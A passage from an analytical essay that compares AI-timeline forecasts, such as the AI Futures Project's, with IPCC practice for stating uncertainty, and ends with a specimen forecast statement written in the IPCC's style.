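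The sixth assessment, in 2021, went further for climate sensitivity and didn't start from the models' range. It drew on a 2020 study by Steven Sherwood and co-authors, who worked out how well each possible sensitivity fits feedback physics, recent warming and ancient climates. Multiplying the three results gave a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. They then changed some assumptions, including the starting probabilities, and reported a wider range of 2.3 to 4.5 °C to allow for those choices. The IPCC's likely range was a little narrower, at 2.5 to 4 °C, and its very likely range was 2 to 5 °C.

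AI forecasters could copy the fifth assessment tomorrow, but they don't yet have the independent evidence to copy the sixth.

### Outcomes without probabilities

Some outcomes matter even if nobody can say how likely they are. In the IPCC's 2021 report, the likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 on a very high emissions pathway is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The report adds that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists understand ice-sheet collapse so poorly. A city planning a flood barrier needs to know about such cases, which the IPCC calls *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes*.

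*Storylines* are another way to do without probabilities. Theodore Shepherd and co-authors described them in 2018 as self-consistent accounts of how events could unfold. Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd had already described four possible futures for Europe's winters, based on how much the air high above the tropics warms and what happens to the winds circling the Arctic. The same approach would suit takeoff, and the two questions could be whether a shortage of chips holds back research once AI labour is plentiful, and whether AI's research taste keeps improving quickly. A planner would learn more from the four combinations of answers than from a median duration.

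*AI 2027* is a storyline too, but many readers took its title as a forecast. Its superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but according to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were later.

David Budescu and co-authors found in experiments that people read the IPCC's likelihood terms as less extreme than the IPCC intends. Many take "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90 percent. Printing the numbers beside the words helps. Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill found a deeper problem in the guidance, which doesn't explain how a decision should differ when a likelihood is held with medium rather than high confidence. They suggest giving several ranges, with more confidence in the wider ones, and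 relying on a wider range when more is at stake.

### How AI forecasters adjust their models

The AI Futures Project publishes both its model's forecasts and each forecaster's all-things-considered view. The differences between the two for the December 2025 model and the August 2026 update are as follows.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Model | Final view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median for an Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
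| | 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| | Superintelligence within 1 year of it | 26% | 30% |
| | Superintelligence within 3 years of it | 43% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| | Automated Coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the model's median and made both tails fatter. He gave a 9 percent chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance that AI would still not match people in general ability by 2050.

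These adjustments are informal versions of the discrepancy term, using judgement instead of the Gaussian process. Their size and direction therefore need justification.

Lifland's two main reasons for later dates are mistakes in the model that nobody has found yet and possible shortages of training data. He supports the first with his experience of one version of the *AI 2027* model, which gave a median of December 2028 when he had moved his own forecast to 2030. By December 2025 he thought the later date looked better. He made the new adjustment smaller because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

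That is a single case, and the latest evidence points the other way. If Lifland and his colleagues' November 2026 forecast is right, the model's date of late 2030 was too late, and Lifland's date of mid-2032 was even further off. Projects tend to run late, so it is reasonable to adjust somewhat towards later dates. But nobody knows which way an undiscovered mistake shifts the model's date, so Kokotajlo's choice is easier to defend than Lifland's.

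The size of the adjustment is also hard to defend. When the team replaced the *AI 2027* model, its median moved by three to five years. Lifland then allowed about a year and a half for the mistakes and omissions that remained. A team could instead base the allowance on how far its past revisions have moved the date, earlier or later, although it would have only a short record to work from.

Halstead explains his cuts even less. He lists several considerations, some of which point to earlier dates, and concludes that the model "feels too confident". It isn't clear what he thinks could go wrong. His figures fit a one-in-seven chance that the model fails badly, in which case an Automated Coder would have no chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20 percent chance by 2035. They fit equally well with a one-in-four chance of a milder failure, in which case those probabilities would be 30 and 50 percent.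 Readers would need to know which he means to work out what evidence should change his mind.

### What the forecasters say is missing

The following omissions come from the forecasters' own explanations.

| Missing from the model | Probable effect | Named by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate limits on training data | Later Automated Coder | Lifland |
| AI that designs chips, speeds up their production and automates the wider economy | Faster takeoff | Lifland, Halstead |
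| A switch to research that needs fewer chips | Faster takeoff | Lifland |
| Steps that have to happen one after another | Fewer very short takeoffs | Halstead |
| AI's soundness of judgement and alignment, if they improve more slowly than its technical skill | Later Automated Coder | Halstead |
| Research taste as evidence about timelines | Earlier Automated Coder | Halstead |
| Learning continuously on the job, and learning from less data | Unclear | Kokotajlo |

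titotal adds economic growth, regulation and how widely the public takes up AI, and notes that a modeller would also have to work out how all these factors interact.

Lifland could make his timeline later and his takeoff faster without contradicting himself because most of the omitted factors that would delay an Automated Coder are different from the ones that would speed up takeoff. He thinks unknown mistakes would slow takeoff too, but that the effects of automated chip production and the wider economy outweigh them. Readers could not have learned this from a general warning that the model is "uncertain".

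Halstead added explicit rules for two omissions. To allow for AI that speeds up chip production, he gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for steps that can't overlap, he gave each run a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum. Before a further reweighting, these rules halve the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and cut the probability of one shorter than six months by a quarter. The rules are specific enough to dispute. By Halstead's own account, automated hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely", so halving their probability may not be enough.

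### As fast as is technically feasible

The largest omission is any slowdown that isn't technical, which AI Futures Project now deliberately leaves out of its forecasts. The group had not been clear about this before August 2026, so setting these forecasts beside its older ones may mean comparing answers to two different questions.

Forecasts that assume no serious slowdown are more useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because it needs to know what happens if it does nothing. Someone choosing a career or a pension needs the unconditional probability. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 20 percent. Halstead's 60 percent then becomes 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, or 50 percent.

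IPCC reports are conditional in the same way, but they present several emissions pathways side by side, including ones with strong climate policy. A headline AI forecast that covers only the fastest pathway can make that pathway look like the default. The group's model can now simulate policies that restrict computation, so the group could publish a slower pathway next to the fast one.

### A graph that did not come from the model

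Readers also need to know which numbers a model produced. titotal discovered that the time horizon graph published with *AI 2027*, next to the explanation of the timelines forecast, didn't come from the timelines model. The caption described each doubling as 15 percent easier than the last, while the model used 10 percent. The first version of the graph also left out the two oldest AI systems in METR's data and plotted the newest at 30 minutes instead of 15.

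titotal's main complaint was about how people used the curve. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo both pointed to new AI systems that landed near it as support for their forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to be sure. If the curve didn't come from the model, a match with it says little about the model.

AI Futures Project apologised and published a revised graph with real model runs. Lifland had meant to use real runs from the start but ran out of time. The group still thinks titotal exaggerates the problem, because it never claimed in the caption that the model had produced the curve. It also points out that the curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's central run, so the graph made the new AI systems look like weaker evidence for short timelines than that run would have.

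The group is right about the direction of the error, and there is no sign that it meant to mislead anyone. But readers could not have known the direction, and the error in the next mislabelled curve might go the other way. In its guidance, the IPCC asks authors for a *traceable account*, which lets a reader follow a finding back to its evidence. Here, adding "illustration, not model output" to the caption would have been enough.

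### Does the uncertainty survive copying?

Other researchers have begun to use the AI Futures Project's forecasts as inputs. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and how long safety measures delay AI. The calculations use a single figure from the AI Futures Project, 18 months, for the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

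An appendix gives the range behind that figure. The model's published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan checks one alternative, a takeoff of 36 months, and calls it a slow case. But every forecast gives at least a 10 percent chance that takeoff will last 43 months (3.6 years) or more. Gan doesn't test anything shorter than 18 months, although at least one forecast has a median of nine months.

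A takeoff shorter than the assumed 18 months matters more to a regulator than a longer one. In Gan's main scenario, both promises can be kept only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the central estimate. With a 36-month takeoff, the minimum falls to 50 percent. Putting nine months into the same formulas, with the same limit on monthly risk, raises it to about 72 percent, because there is less time for safety research. A regulator who relied on the published 36-month check would conclude that the takeoff figure hardly matters, or that 18 months is a cautious choice.

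A companion paper by Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, covers how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause. It uses the same 18 months, makes the same single check and also gives the wider range only in an appendix. In that check, the last date at which the agreement holds moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, but the risk of catastrophe with a three-year mutual pause rises from 2.3 to 10.3 percent.

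Gan says plainly that these inputs are judgements, not estimates, and the first paper repeats its analysis with three lower probabilities of catastrophe. The takeoff time deserved similar treatment. The simplest way would be to run the calculation for takeoffs of 6, 9, 18, 36 and 120 months and report the results in the main text.

### Should anyone act on these numbers?

titotal thinks people shouldn't. In physics, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good record against data before anyone relies on it, and titotal argues that the *AI 2027* model had neither. On this view, precise yearly forecasts create false confidence, and even the wide distributions that accompany them greatly understate the uncertainty. titotal declined to offer a rival model for the same reason and recommends plans that can survive extreme uncertainty.

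AI Futures Project answers that people can't avoid forecasting, since someone who ignores AI when choosing a career is acting as if it were far away. The alternative to a flawed model is therefore intuition alone, and the group thinks a model plus intuition does better. It also finds "extreme uncertainty" too vague to act on, because spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years would justify very different plans from giving some weight to AI companies' own short timelines.

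The last point is the group's best, and titotal's own position illustrates it. titotal is confident that AI cannot take off through software improvements alone, which is itself a forecast with large consequences for planning. But the group's argument only supports using models to organise one's thinking, not treating 60 percent as a measured quantity.

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith draw this distinction in *Escape from Model-Land* (2019). They call the imaginary world in which a model is perfect "model-land", and a probability calculated there describes that world. They describe two ways out. If a forecaster makes similar predictions again and again, comparing them with events shows how far to trust the next one. If the forecast is about conditions nobody has seen, only expert judgement about the model's weaknesses can connect it to reality. The IPCC's downgrade from 90 percent to "likely"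 is an example of the second. So are Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments, without which the published percentages would describe only the model.

Sarma and colleagues focus on how to prepare for a range of possibilities rather than on when advanced AI will arrive. Military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts the same way. They also want forecasts to show how different policies would change the outcome, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether a particular action would reduce that chance.

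Their plans include triggers for reconsidering. Plans that assume slow progress would need revising if, for example, AI completed software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automated more than half of AI research. The second trigger is hard to apply in practice. In January 2026, Kwa guessed that AI could already do 25 to 50 percent of research tasks, so it may have crossed the threshold since then, and outsiders have no good way to check.

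### Choosing a plan without choosing a model

*Robust decision making* is a method for planning when people can't agree on a model. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out at RAND in 2003. Analysts test possible plans against many plausible futures and look for the conditions that make each plan fail. They then change the plan to handle those conditions and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well across the futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

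In this invented example, a government has to decide how quickly to protect AI companies against theft and sabotage. The numbers are total costs, including damage, in arbitrary units. An option's *regret* is how much more it costs than the best option in the same future.

| Option | AI replaces top researchers in 2027 | In 2032 | After 2040 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash programme now | 20 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
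| Build in stages, speed up if triggers are met | 40 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Ordinary schedule | 100 | 40 | 5 | 80 |

Building in stages has the smallest worst-case regret. It is also the cheapest option on average for any probability of the 2027 case up to about 45 percent, if the other two cases are equally likely. Officials therefore don't need to agree on the exact probability, and two who put it at 5 and 40 percent can support the same plan. But someone who accepts the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and his colleagues puts the probability above 45 percent and should want the crash programme.

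The choice of policy also depends on which futures the table includes. Leaving out the last column because slow progress seems too implausible would give the crash programme the smallest worst-case regret.

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) applies similar thinking to individuals and charities, arguing that nobody should have short or long timelines because informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, had an 80 percent interval at the time of 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord says a sensible official would summarise such a forecast as "no idea when", which is closer to its meaning than "four years".

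Ord concludes from this that governments should do much more to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer to produce results. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. Founding an organisation or training students can also be worthwhile at those odds.

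In a comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt accepts the wide distribution but still thinks most people should focus on early arrival. Greenblatt expects work on early arrival to achieve more, because those cases are riskier and fewer people are working on them, and thinks this work usually remains useful if AI comes later. Greenblatt also gives a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, which would leave Ord's book with about half its value.

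Greenblatt and Ord both wrote before METR's assessment of Anthropic. That assessment strengthens Greenblatt's side, but there is still a case for some slower projects. Ord's method also works with different probabilities, so anyone can put in a new one and see which projects are still worth starting.

### A specimen statement

An AI forecast in the IPCC's style would state its condition first, keep likelihood separate from confidence, and give a number only where the evidence supports one. The example below, for December 2026, uses "likely" for an Automated Coder by January 2030 because METR's evidence arrived after Halstead's 60 percent estimate and points to earlier dates. Confidence is low because that evidence comes from one company and outsiders can't see most of it. Following Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, the example also includes a weaker claim that deserves more confidence.

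> This forecast assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and does not cover the chance that governments or companies will slow it down. An Automated Coder will *likely* (66–100%) exist by January 2030 (*low confidence*: limited evidence, medium agreement). We have *high confidence* only that the probability is above 33%. The time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could be a few months to more than ten years. We give no likelihoods within this range, because they would depend on untested assumptions about research taste and the need for chips. AI might replace the best human researchers as early as 2027. Forecasters disagree about whether this is probable, but plans should cover it because the consequences would be so large. The models leave out separate limits on training data, which would probably delay an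 Automated Coder, and AI's effect on chip production, which would probably speed up takeoff. We used the AI Futures Model (August 2026, updated in November) and Kwa's model (February 2026). We will revise this statement if the recent acceleration at Anthropic fades over its next few models, or if other companies report one of similar size.
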